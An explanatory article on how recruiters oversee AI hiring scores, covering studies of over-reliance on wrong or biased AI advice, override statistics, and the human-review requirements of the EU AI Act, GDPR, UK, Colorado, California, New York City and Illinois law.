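Recruiters may not realise how much they leave to the software. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters in late 2025 about generative AI. The recruiters used it for tasks such as writing job descriptions, interview questions and rating guides, and summarising interviews. The great majority felt that they alone made the hiring decisions.

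The recruiters' descriptions of their work were less reassuring. One recruiter had an AI agent that approved about 15% of candidates, and she said she could "almost blindly" send these people to an interview. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the bot did what she told it. Another recruiter said he passed AI summaries of his interviews to hiring managers, who could check them against the transcripts but very rarely did. A hiring manager who disagrees with a score after reading such a summary is still relying on evidence that software has shaped.

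The rating guide can also contain errors. A recruitment director told Surati and colleagues that his team had used an AI-written guide without noticing that the seventh item didn't belong there, and had ranked candidates inappropriately as a result. Rating the candidates again by hand with the same guide wouldn't have fixed this.

Several recruiters also worried about their own skills. One young recruiter was trying to rely less on ChatGPT because she feared being unable to do her job without it. Another used it to write screening questions about technologies she didn't know, and felt she was just "reading from a prompter". She admitted she would learn much more from proper training. But AI had helped her understand unfamiliar jobs, and another recruiter in the study had learned to write Excel formulas with it.

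This is weak evidence that AI makes recruiters worse at judging people, because the researchers relied on recruiters' accounts of themselves and didn't test their skill. The sample was also small and self-selected, and 19 of the 22 participants came from messages to 560 people on LinkedIn. The worry is still plausible, because recruiters who seldom assess an answer from scratch get little practice at it, and they need that skill when they doubt a score. Many in the study said that when they used their own judgement, they relied on gut instinct and whether the person would fit the company's culture. Overrides made on that basis could easily be worse than the scores.

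### How often recruiters override a score

HireVue's explainability statement and readiness guide give no override rate. Nor do Li and colleagues, Surati and colleagues, Privacy International or the ICO.

The nearest figure comes from a survey of 1,000 UK HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, which the ICO cites. In the survey, 37% said they automated rejections entirely, which means nobody overrides a low score before the rejection goes out. But the survey covered recruitment in general, and some of these rejections may have followed from simple rules, such as requiring applicants to have the right to work in the country.

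A published override rate could also mislead. Suppose a recruiter has 1,000 applicants, opens 150 recordings from the top of the list and overrides the score 15 times. She has overridden 10% of the scores she reviewed but only 1.5% of all the scores. If all 15 were high scorers whom she rejected, she has not advanced any low scorers, but the vendor could truthfully advertise the 10% as a sign of active human oversight. It would be more useful to report separately how many low scorers recruiters advanced and how many high scorers they rejected, along with how many low scorers' recordings they opened. Vendors could probably calculate these figures from their usage logs.

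## What the law requires of a human reviewer

Those usage logs may also become legal evidence. Several laws depend on whether a person decided about an applicant or only approved the software's decision, and an employer that claims its recruiters decide may have to prove it.

The EU's AI Act will require employers to appoint a human reviewer for recruitment software. European and British data protection law, and newer rules in California and Colorado, mainly target decisions that software makes or heavily shapes, so a reviewer with real influence can exempt the employer from some of these rules. New York City and Illinois regulate AI in hiring without requiring human review. Almost all of these rules apply equally to personality, competency and suitability scores, so the differences between the scores matter less in law than in the research.

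### The power to reverse a score

The AI Act classifies software that evaluates job candidates as high-risk. It makes an exception for some systems that only do minor or preparatory tasks, but never for systems that profile people, so a vendor of personality scores can't claim this exception.

Article 14 requires the vendor to design the software so that the employer's staff can oversee it. These staff must be able to understand what the system can and can't do and notice when it malfunctions. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must also be able to interpret the output correctly and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. They must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output in any particular case. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

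Leila's recruiter must therefore be able to advance her despite her score of 2 for adaptability. Article 14 does not clearly require the software to let the recruiter change that score to a 4, so a product that lets recruiters overrule scores but not change them may well comply.

How much the recruiter has to know is less clear. To interpret an emotional stability score correctly, she would arguably need to know that scores from two models that supposedly measure the trait may barely agree. A vendor that shows her only a percentile tells her very little about the score's limits.

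Both articles are about what reviewers can do. Neither sets a minimum number of recordings to watch or requires anyone to look at every rejected applicant. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it, but no such rule applies to recruitment.

These duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 27 July 2026 as the date it took effect. According to another law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the part of the Act containing both articles now applies from 2 December 2027 to the group of high-risk systems that includes recruitment software. Under Article 111, private employers' older systems generally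 fall under these duties only if their design changes significantly. Replacing the language model behind the scores may well count as such a change, though a vendor could dispute that.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, and adding a human reviewer doesn't make such a system legal. The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices* (2025) interpret "workplace" to include candidates during hiring. They also limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data such as the face or voice, so it doesn't cover emotions inferred from transcripts.

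A personality trait isn't an emotion, so the ban doesn't seem to cover a conscientiousness score based on a transcript. It's less clear whether the ban covers scores based on the face and voice. Software can note "occasional light smiles", as Hu and colleagues' system did, without inferring a feeling. But if the software labels Leila anxious as a step towards giving her a low emotional stability score, using it probably breaks the ban.

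### When producing the score counts as deciding

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to these interviews. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. An employer can still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law authorises it or if the applicant explicitly consents. If the employer relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can ask for a person to intervene, give her side and contest the result.

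The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (SCHUFA, C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA about her score, and the agency maintained that the lender had made the decision. The Court rejected that argument, which is similar to one a recruitment vendor might make, that its software only produces a score and the recruiter decides.

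The Court ruled this way mainly because the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, and because SCHUFA's reading would have left a gap in the law. The agency would have owed the woman no explanation under these rules, and the bank couldn't have explained a score it hadn't produced.

In Leila's case the retailer is in the bank's position. If it rejects nearly everyone in the bottom tier, putting an applicant in that tier probably counts as the decision, even if a recruiter confirms the rejection. But the Court did not set a percentage for "strongly", and a recruiter who rejects 95% of the bottom tier may be following the score or may have watched the recordings and agreed with it. The vendor's role also differs somewhat from that of SCHUFA, which produced scores as its own business. An interview vendor usually scores applicants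 on the employer's instructions, which probably leaves most of the duties with the employer.

Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a reviewer's oversight must be more than a token gesture, and she needs the authority and competence to change the decision. She should also consider all the relevant data, which for an interview presumably includes the answers as well as the score.

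HireVue's option of having a recruiter rate the answers by hand may help an employer that relies on consent, because consent means little if an applicant who refuses loses the chance at the job. Even if Leila's consent is valid, she still has the right to ask for a human to review her rejection.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. A decision now counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Personality scoring is clearly profiling, so a recruiter who relies on a score presumably has to show that she contributed more to the decision herself.

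British employers can automate decisions more freely than those in the EU, except where they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. In return they must tell applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though ministers can issue regulations on it. The regulator, the ICO, is more concrete in its older *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (2023), where it expects reviewers to weigh the recommendation, consider all the input data and take other factors into account.

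The manager in the ICO's case study reads the green applications and glances at the red ones. He is probably meaningfully involved when he shortlists someone, but his rejections of red candidates look automated. The Act's test applies to a decision about a particular person, so reviewing one applicant carefully can't make up for ignoring another.

British courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA judgment, which came after the UK left the EU. They might still reach a similar result because of the reference to profiling.

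### Colorado wants proof

Colorado describes the human reviewer in more detail than any of the other jurisdictions. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) page, the governor signed a new law on 14 May 2026 to replace a 2024 Act that never took effect. From 1 January 2027, the new law will apply to decisions in which an automated output "materially influences" the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people or constraining the employer's choice.

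Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a rejected applicant can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained to review the decision and have the authority to approve, modify or override it. She must also consider the relevant primary evidence available, and she may not default to the software's output. For a video interview, the primary evidence is presumably the recording, so reading the score report or an AI summary wouldn't be enough.

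The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the score's intended use, its main limitations, the kinds of data behind it, and the principal factors that produced it. A vendor could list those factors without revealing the exact weights if its model is a weighted sum, but may not know them if it uses a language model that returns only a number.

The employer has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Applicants can have factual errors in their personal data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. Leila could probably get the retailer to fix a transcript that has "hated" where she said "aided", but she couldn't make it change her score of 2. The reviewer could still overrule the score and put her through.

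On 19 November the state's attorney general adopted detailed rules under the law. Matt Staney, who writes a newsletter about recruiting, quotes parts of them in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026). According to Staney, the rules presume that a score influenced the decision if the employer looked at it before or while deciding. To rebut this, the employer needs evidence that the person deciding independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Evidence that the employer went against the software's output also counts.

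In one example in the rules, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. But if the manager simply picks whoever the software ranked first and considers no other evidence, the presumption stands.

An employer that rebuts the presumption avoids most of the law's duties, including the duty to offer a human review. This gives it a reason to keep good records, but also a reason to collect a few overrides for show. Overrides alone don't prove careful review, because a recruiter who overruled scores at random would also produce many of them.

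If the law applies, the employer must explain the tool's role within 30 days of rejecting someone. Staney reports that the employer has 10 days to confirm a request for human review and 45 days to finish the review, and that AI may not assist with it. An August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would also have required employers to tell applicants their score if it was a principal reason for the rejection, along with the role of any human reviewers.

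Only the attorney general can enforce this, and it is uncertain when he will. Until 2030, he must usually give employers 60 days to fix a violation first. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wanted a binding delay of at least a year. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained on its behalf that the attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

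*Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement of the 2024 Act on 27 April 2026. On 3 December, Staney wrote that the November rules weren't final yet and that enforcement was on hold until two weeks after the judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. But the April order came before the new law existed, so employers probably shouldn't count on it to protect them in January.

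### The complaint over Intuit's use of HireVue

An employer can break discrimination law whether or not a person reviewed the score. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a complaint against HireVue and the software company Intuit with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. *Complaint of Discrimination* (ACLU, 2025) concerns D.K., an Indigenous Deaf woman who speaks with a deaf accent. She had worked for Intuit for several years, received good feedback and annual bonuses, and was seeking promotion to seasonal manager.

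Intuit had D.K. take a HireVue video interview. The trade publication HR Dive reports that she had asked for human-made captions so that she could follow the questions. The complaint alleges that HireVue's software was unlikely to recognise her speech accurately. She didn't get the job, and the feedback advised her to "practice active listening", according to *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, a case page from her lawyers at Public Justice.

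Intuit denies the claims, and HireVue says Intuit didn't use an AI-backed assessment, according to Fisher Phillips' *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny*. If HireVue is right, the case is about how people judged a recorded interview and has little to do with automated scores. Neither agency appears to have announced a finding by early December 2026, but federal discrimination charges are normally confidential, so a settlement could go unnoticed.

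The dispute shows how hard it is for an applicant to find out whether there was a score to override. If there was one, a manager who knew D.K.'s record would have had several years of evidence about her communication, which is better than a few minutes of video.

### California, New York City and Illinois

California's rules on automated decisions start to bind employers on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's law (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The rules apply only to businesses that the state's privacy law covers, which are mostly large companies and those that trade heavily in personal data. They also cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement.

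To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. An employer can avoid these rules more easily than Colorado's, because the score can strongly influence the decision as long as somebody with authority analyses it properly.

If nobody does, the employer must notify applicants in advance and normally let them opt out. It can refuse opt-outs if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. It can also refuse them if it uses the tool only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Personality scores may not qualify for this second exception, because it isn't obvious that agreeableness is an ability, and there is little evidence that trait scores from video predict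 job performance.

New York City's Local Law 144 covers a scoring tool if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, the law applies if the score counts for 40% of the decision and an interview and a work sample count for 30% each, but not if the interview counts for 40% and the score for 30%. Covered employers need an independent bias audit every year and must give candidates notice. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer can refuse.

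The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act is the only one of these laws written specifically for recorded interviews. Before the interview, the employer must tell the applicant that it may use AI, explain how the AI works and what general characteristics it evaluates, and get her consent. An employer that relies solely on the AI's analysis to choose people for an in-person interview must also report the race and ethnicity of those who do and don't advance, but it can reject applicants the AI doesn't select without human review.

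### Three reviewers

Suppose three recruiters work with the same scores and all have the authority to overrule them. Dana approves the ranked list without watching any recordings. Piotr watches the recordings of applicants just above or below the threshold and lets the other scores stand. Grace receives only the recordings of applicants above the threshold, but she watches all of them and often disagrees with the software. The table shows how the law would most likely treat each recruiter's review.

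| Law | Dana: approves every rank | Piotr: watches borderline recordings | Grace: sees only those above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Can reverse scores, but over-relies on them | Probably enough for borderline applicants, unclear for others | Can't reverse rejections she never sees |
| GDPR and UK law | Probably automated | Human for borderline applicants, probably automated for others | Automated below the threshold |
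| California | Applies | Applies to applicants he skips | Applies below the threshold |
| Colorado | Applies | Employer may rebut for those he watches | Applies below the threshold |
| New York City | Applies | Applies, since the score alone decides for some | Applies, since the score alone rejects some |
| Illinois reporting duty | Probably applies | Unclear | Applies if the next stage is in person |

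Dana is the easiest case under most of the laws because she adds nothing to the score, but the AI Act is an exception. Her employer could argue that it met Article 26 by giving her authority and good training, whatever she then did. A regulator could reply that someone who never looks at candidates' answers isn't overseeing the system. The text supports the regulator's view better, but it doesn't set a minimum amount of review.

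Piotr concentrates on scores near the threshold, where a small error is most likely to change the outcome. Leila scored 3.0 against a threshold of 3.2, so he would probably review her case properly. He wouldn't do the same for an applicant who scored 1.8, even if a broken transcript had caused the low score. The GDPR and the UK Act concern decisions about individuals, which suggests that a reviewer should judge each applicant's case separately. An employer might argue that choosing which scores to check is meaningful oversight of the whole process, and neither text explicitly rules this out.

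Grace may well be the best judge of the three, but Leila's application never reaches her. Nobody at the retailer considered Leila herself, so it would seem weak for the retailer to argue that a person was involved because a person chose the threshold of 3.2. People at a bank also choose the score below which it refuses loans. The Colorado presumption that Staney quotes also fits Leila's case badly, because it applies when the employer has looked at the score. The law's own definition probably covers her anyway, because the threshold constrained the decision.

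Leila could still ask for a human review after her rejection. The GDPR generally gives the retailer a month to respond, and Colorado's rules allow up to 45 days. By then another applicant may have the job, and neither law clearly requires the retailer to reopen it.

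## How recruiters respond when automated advice is wrong

A recruiter who can overrule scores only helps Leila if they notice that her 2 for adaptability is wrong. Researchers have tested how people respond to wrong advice in hiring and similar tasks, but nobody seems to have tested this with personality scores from recorded interviews. Most participants read résumés or short written profiles, and many weren't recruiters.

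### Good and bad overrides

Advice can be right or wrong, and a recruiter can follow it or reject it. This table uses the definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure them.

| | Recruiter follows the advice | Recruiter rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Right decision | Under-reliance (a bad override) |
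| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Right decision (a good override) |

An override rate counts both good and bad overrides. Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations to shortlist or reject someone, and 80 of them are right. Amir and Beth each override ten, so both have an override rate of 10%. Amir overrides only wrong recommendations and ends up with 90 right decisions, while Beth overrides only right ones and ends up with 70.

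For yes-or-no decisions like these, the effect of overriding is easy to calculate:

final accuracy = software's accuracy + good overrides − bad overrides

Each term is a share of all decisions, so overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides reject wrong advice. This gets harder as the software improves. If the software is right 80% of the time, a recruiter who overrides at random makes four bad overrides for every good one.

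*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection problem. Psychologists use this approach to measure separately how well people can tell two things apart and how readily they report a problem. If an employer urges a recruiter to override more often, she may become more willing to override scores without getting better at spotting wrong ones.

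Following wrong advice isn't always over-reliance in the everyday sense, because the recruiter might have made the same mistake alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes this objection to studies that only count how often people agree with the software. Researchers can address it by recording each person's decision before showing the advice, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes. If a recruiter gives Leila a 4, then changes it to a 2 after seeing the software's wrong score of 2, the software probably caused the mistake.

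Employers would struggle to fill in the table for their own recruiters because they can find out how well the people they hired are doing, but rarely how the people they rejected would have done. With a personality score, it is also unclear whether "right" means matching observers' ratings or predicting good work. Experimenters avoid these problems by using tasks with a known answer or by deciding in advance which candidate is better.

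### Recruiters trusted the software less but followed it more

In *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) tested 694 French professionals involved in hiring at their companies. About half had at least three years of hiring experience. Each read a job advertisement for an HR manager and two short fictional résumés, one well suited to the job and the other clearly weaker.

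Some participants got no recommendation. The others saw one from either the head of a recruitment agency or an invented AI product called HR Predict. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation favoured the stronger or the weaker candidate. Participants then scored both candidates out of ten, chose one and said how trustworthy they found the recommendation.

They said they trusted the human expert more, by 0.44 points on a nine-point scale. The gap was about the same when the recommendation favoured the weaker candidate. But their choices showed the opposite pattern:

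| Recommendation | Share who ranked the weaker candidate first |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Human expert favoured the weaker candidate | 40% |
| Software favoured the weaker candidate | 55% |

Without advice, participants scored the stronger candidate about half a point higher than the weaker one on average. When the software gave wrong advice, they scored the weaker candidate about 0.2 points higher than the stronger one. Correct advice barely changed the scores and had no measurable benefit in this experiment.

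In the group without advice, 36% chose the weaker candidate, so many of the people who followed the wrong advice would have made the same choice anyway. The software probably changed the decisions of about one participant in five. The 36% also suggests that the choice was less clear-cut than the researchers intended.

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux see signs of automation bias but don't claim to have proved it. Participants may have assumed that the software had noticed something in the résumés that they had missed, which would be understandable with an unfamiliar system. Only 5% of them used such software regularly, and 63% had never used it.

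More experienced recruiters seemed slightly more likely to choose the weaker candidate when the software recommended that person. But the result was borderline and the paper gives two different sample sizes for the analysis, so this finding wouldn't be a safe basis for choosing reviewers.

These participants could compare two short résumés in about a minute. Checking a recommendation against recorded interviews takes much longer, so recruiters may be tempted to rely on the recommendation more, although a recording also gives them more evidence for rejecting it. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* also found that people failed to dismiss wrong advice in a personnel selection task, and that explaining the advice didn't fix this.

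### Why better software can mean less checking

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that recruiters may make worse decisions with better software because they check less. In his model, the software gives each candidate a signal s between 0 and 1, and good candidates tend to get higher signals. A number a describes the software's precision. At a = 1 the signal is useless, and as a grows it approaches perfection. If a share p of all candidates are good, the probability that a candidate with signal s is good is:

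P = p·sᵃ⁻¹ / [p·sᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − p)·(1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹]

In the model, the recruiter can follow the signal or check the candidate herself, which always reveals the truth. A right decision is worth 1 to her, and checking subtracts C. She therefore checks only when P lies between C and 1 − C, where her chance of a mistake without checking is greater than C.

Suppose half of the candidates are good and C is 0.1. If the software is right 75% of the time on its own (a = 2), the recruiter checks 80% of candidates and gets 1.0% of all decisions wrong. If it is right 85% of the time (a ≈ 2.7), she checks only 49% and gets 1.6% wrong, because she accepts many more recommendations unchecked, even though each one is more reliable. With much better software, her mistakes would become rarer again.

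The recruiter is acting reasonably, because saving effort matters more to her than avoiding the extra mistakes. An employer that cares only about the mistakes is worse off.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that checking reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua says the same tension would remain if effort only made decisions more accurate. But a recruiter who is less accurate than the software even after checking carefully could do better by checking less.

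### The experiment with 181 recruiters

To test his theory, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters with at least a year's experience, at their normal hourly rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each had an hour to review 44 résumés for a software engineering job and decide whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. He built the résumés from an international survey that had tested people's maths skills, so he could check the recruiters' judgments against real scores.

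He randomly assigned recruiters to work without software or with software that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and told them roughly how accurate it was. They reviewed four résumés alone and eight with their assigned software, and learned after each one whether they were right. The main results come from the remaining 32 résumés, for which recruiters got no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

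| Software | Advice followed | Right decisions | Time per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| Right 75% of the time | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Always right | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 75% software were right slightly more often than those with the 85% software, but the one-percentage-point gap could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The gap was clearer on a ten-point measure that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, though still borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

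The difference in time is much more convincing. However, recruiters with the 85% software spent about as long on each résumé as those with no software, so the 75% software seems to have made people look harder, rather than the better software making them less attentive. The number of times they clicked to reveal more of a résumé hardly differed between the groups.

In the group with perfect software, every override was a mistake, so the overrides measure only under-reliance. These recruiters knew that the software was right more than 99% of the time and had eight practice rounds to confirm it, yet they rejected about 15% of its recommendations. Recruiters with more HR experience gained less from the perfect software than others did, apparently because they were keener to use their own judgement.

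### Would they have done better by following the software?

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the recruiters with the 85% software could have been right 85% of the time by accepting every recommendation, but their own judgement brought this down to 74%. The recruiters with the 75% software did almost exactly as well as the software would have done alone. He concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one rather than try to keep them alert.

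For every 100 recommendations from the 85%-accurate software, recruiters overrode about 26 and made about 11 fewer correct decisions than the software alone. By the formula above, roughly 8 of those overrides were good and 18 were bad. These two figures are estimates from Dell'Acqua's averages, since he doesn't report how many overrides were good.

| Per 100 résumés | 85% software | 75% software |
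|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 67 | 52 |
| Right advice rejected | 18 | 23 |
| Wrong advice followed | 7 | 1 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 8 | 24 |

The recruiters whose software was 85% accurate could tell good advice from bad to some extent. They rejected about half of the wrong recommendations and only about a fifth of the right ones. They still lost accuracy because, with 85 right recommendations and only 15 wrong ones, they rejected more right ones than wrong ones.

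The estimate for the 75% software is hard to believe because it implies that recruiters caught 24 of 25 errors, although recruiters working alone got more than a quarter of their decisions wrong. Small inaccuracies in the published averages, or in how the experiment counted whether recruiters followed the advice, could explain some of this. But the override rates of 26% and 47% would still have misled an employer that took frequent overrides as a sign of trouble, since the group that overrode less lost far more accuracy relative to its software.

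Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions gave different percentages for the two imperfect systems, but they also described the systems in different words. They said that one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some", so it is unclear which of these differences mattered. He is more optimistic about the result for time and effort.

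In the working paper on the experiment, recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than those with no AI, though the difference could be chance. A popular account of the experiment, in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, says instead that they made worse decisions.

Collins is right about this task, but his argument depends on knowing how accurate the software is. In the experiment, the software predicted a maths score that the researcher could look up. An employer with a conscientiousness score from a video doesn't know how often the higher-scoring candidate is the better worker, so it can't know whether following every score would lead to better choices than its recruiters make. The recruiters in the experiment also spent less than a minute on each résumé, and someone who watches ten minutes of video might learn more.

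### When people can adjust the number

A recruiter who can correct scores could change Leila's 2 to a 3 instead of only accepting or rejecting it. Sele and Chugunova (2024) studied adjustments like this in *Putting a human in the loop*, though not with recruiters. Their 292 participants were 24 years old on average, and more than half studied at ETH Zurich, a technical university.

Participants predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test, from 0 to 100, using nine facts about each student, such as family background and favourite subject. They could choose estimates from a statistical model or another person, and knew that both were off by 15 to 20 points on average. The two sets of estimates were nearly identical by design. One group had to submit the estimates unchanged, while the other could adjust them.

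Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they couldn't change the estimates and 73% of the time when they could. Those who could change the estimates were also more confident in their final predictions. Although participants had a financial incentive to be accurate, this group's predictions were slightly less accurate, with an average error of 18.0 points compared with 17.4 for the group that couldn't adjust anything.

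Participants adjusted the least accurate estimates less often and by smaller amounts. They adjusted 60% of the worst quarter of estimates, which were at least 26 points off, compared with 64% of the more accurate ones. When they made an adjustment, it averaged 9.6 points for the worst quarter and 11.3 points for the rest.

This is less strange than it sounds, because participants saw the same nine facts as the model. A student whose result didn't fit those facts would probably have surprised them too. A recruiter who reads only the transcript that the software scored is in a similar position. One who watches the recording, or knows that running a market stall at a day's notice is hard, has information beyond the transcript. This experiment can't show whether she would add more information than error.

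The increase in uptake may also make it easier for vendors to sell employers software that lets recruiters adjust scores, even if the adjustments make the scores worse.

### Experiments with recorded answers

The experiment closest to a recorded interview is in *Changing the means of managerial work* (Langer, König and Busch, 2020). Its 122 participants, 71% of them students, played hiring managers looking for sales managers. In each of five rounds, they could listen to recordings of about a minute in which six applicants introduced themselves, and then chose one to hire. Thirty speakers who had learned prepared texts made the recordings.

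Some participants saw an automated ranking of the applicants' job fit before listening to their recordings. Others saw it after making a first choice, which they could then change, and a third group saw no ranking. The ranking didn't reliably improve choices, and seeing it first didn't save a significant amount of time. Participants took nearly six minutes per round on average, about long enough to hear all six recordings. They had only 30 recordings to hear and no other work waiting, unlike a recruiter with 1,000 applicants.

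The task was also easy. By the fourth round, nearly everyone chose one of the best applicants, with or without help. Because the ranking was always right, the experiment couldn't show whether people who listen to recordings notice a wrong ranking. The ranking was a suitability score, so the experiment is weak evidence of how they would have treated a conscientiousness score.

More recent studies use real AI interviews, but they also don't test how recruiters react to wrong scores. In two experiments, Aka and colleagues found that finalists chosen with the help of AI interview reports passed their final interviews about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. This suggests that the reports contained useful information on average, but it doesn't show that recruiters recognised the misleading ones. Avery and colleagues compared recruiters with software, which doesn't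 test recruiters' reactions to wrong scores either.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, calls for experiments that compare people working alone, people who see an AI prediction, and people who see both the prediction and the evidence behind it. It also recommends recording people's judgements without the AI's advice and measuring how often they correct errors and how serious those errors are. In a study of personality scores, recruiters could rate applicants from video recordings, then see scores, some of which the researchers had made wrong, and rate the applicants again. The researchers would still need a good independent measure of each applicant's personality to know which changes were improvements.

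## Whether human review reduces discrimination

Some scoring errors are random, but others follow a pattern, as when software gives women, or people with a certain accent, lower scores than their answers deserve. Lawmakers who require human review hope that recruiters will notice and overrule such scores. Vendors who market their software as unbiased appeal instead to the hope that its scores will restrain prejudiced recruiters.

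Either hope can be reasonable, depending on who is more biased and how much the recruiter relies on the software. Suppose her final rating is a weighted average of her own judgement and the software's score, with weight w on the software:

final gap = (1 − w) × recruiter's gap + w × software's gap

Each gap is the number of points by which men outscore equally good women. When w is 0.5, the final gap is the average of the recruiter's gap and the software's. If the recruiter's gap is 4 points and the software's is 0, the final gap is 2, half what it would be if she scored alone. If her gap is 0 and the software's is 10, the final gap is 5, half what it would be with the software alone. But if her gap is 4 and the software's is 10, the final gap is 7, so the combined score is fairer than the software's but less fair than hers.

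*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing human oversight, uses software that scores recorded interviews as one of its examples. It describes unfair discrimination there as judging applicants to be less suitable than they actually are. This is hard to measure because employers can't observe applicants' actual suitability. Four large studies have found ways around this problem, though none used video.

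### Participants copied the software's racial bias

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited Americans online to screen résumés for 16 occupations, half of them high-paid (such as nurse practitioner) and half low-paid (such as housekeeper). Each list had two qualified white men, two qualified men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and one unqualified man. Names and club memberships signalled each man's race. To make the four qualified candidates comparable, the researchers used work histories that other participants had rated as about equally strong.

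Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Anyone who avoided the unqualified man therefore had to pick two men from one racial group and one from the other. The researchers measured which group got the majority. Each participant did this once without advice and three times with simulated AI recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias matched how three real language models had ranked such résumés. In the severe version, the AI recommended everyone from one group and nobody from the other.

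The final analysis covered 528 participants and 1,526 lists. These are the results for the well-paid jobs:

| AI advice | Advice favoured white men | Participants favoured white men |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white men | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white men | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards other men | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards other men | 0% | 9% |

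Without advice, participants showed no significant racial preference, so the software had no gap to correct. With moderately biased advice, they reproduced the bias almost exactly. Wilson told the University of Washington's news service, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". This slightly overstates their resistance to obvious bias, because they also followed the severely biased advice about 90% of the time.

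Participants who thought the AI's recommendations were poor quality were still influenced by them. They were much less likely to favour white men for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only the other candidates. People with hiring experience weren't reliably less influenced.

Recruiters may copy the AI's recommendations less often than the participants did, for two reasons. First, the four good candidates were equally qualified, so participants had no strong reason to reject the advice. Second, participants picked the unqualified man on 15% of the lists, although the AI never recommended him. Wilson and colleagues excluded those lists, but the mistakes suggest that many participants weren't reading very carefully.

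However, real recruiters would have the same trouble noticing a moderate bias. Each participant saw only one list with moderately biased advice. If an AI recommends two white men out of four good candidates, one list isn't enough to tell whether the AI is biased or chose them for something in their résumés.

Some participants took an implicit association test before they screened the résumés, and the others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when, for example, white faces and high-status words share a key. Employers often use such tests in unconscious bias training. Taking the test first seemed to make choices less stereotypical. For well-paid jobs, the preference for Black or Hispanic men rose by about 13%.

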